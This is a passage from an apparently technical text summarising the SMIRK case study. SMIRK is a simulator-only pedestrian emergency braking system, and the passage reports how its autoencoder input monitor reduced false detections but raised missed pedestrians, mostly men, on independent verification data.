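*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes the testing of a complete system of this kind. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator, and its developers say nobody should use it in a real vehicle. A radar finds objects ahead, a neural network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and an autoencoder rejects images unlike the training data to keep the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones. The network had ordinary training, so the case illustrates the testing but not the effect of adversarial training.

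The team set limits in advance and measured the network with and without the autoencoder. Engineers who had not helped develop the network then repeated the measurements on separate verification data.

| | Limit | Development team's test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% → 0.012% | 0.21% → 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% → 0.31% | 0.18% → 3.2% |

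The autoencoder brought false detections under the limit in both tests. It seemed to have almost no downside in the first test, but on the verification data it raised the number of missed pedestrians almost eighteenfold. The miss rate was still within the 7% limit, so the system passed.

Men accounted for 92% of the increase in missed pedestrian images. The number of misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for men, but only from 74 to 87 for women and from 4,126 to 4,329 for children. A team that retrains a classifier should likewise check the false-alarm rate for each group of familiar inputs, because an overall rate of 5% could hide one group that the monitor rejects far more often.

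In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked in the other 13 scenarios, which contained cones, spheres and other simple shapes. Tests on a slightly varied copy of each scenario were also successful, but there were too few tests to measure rare failures.
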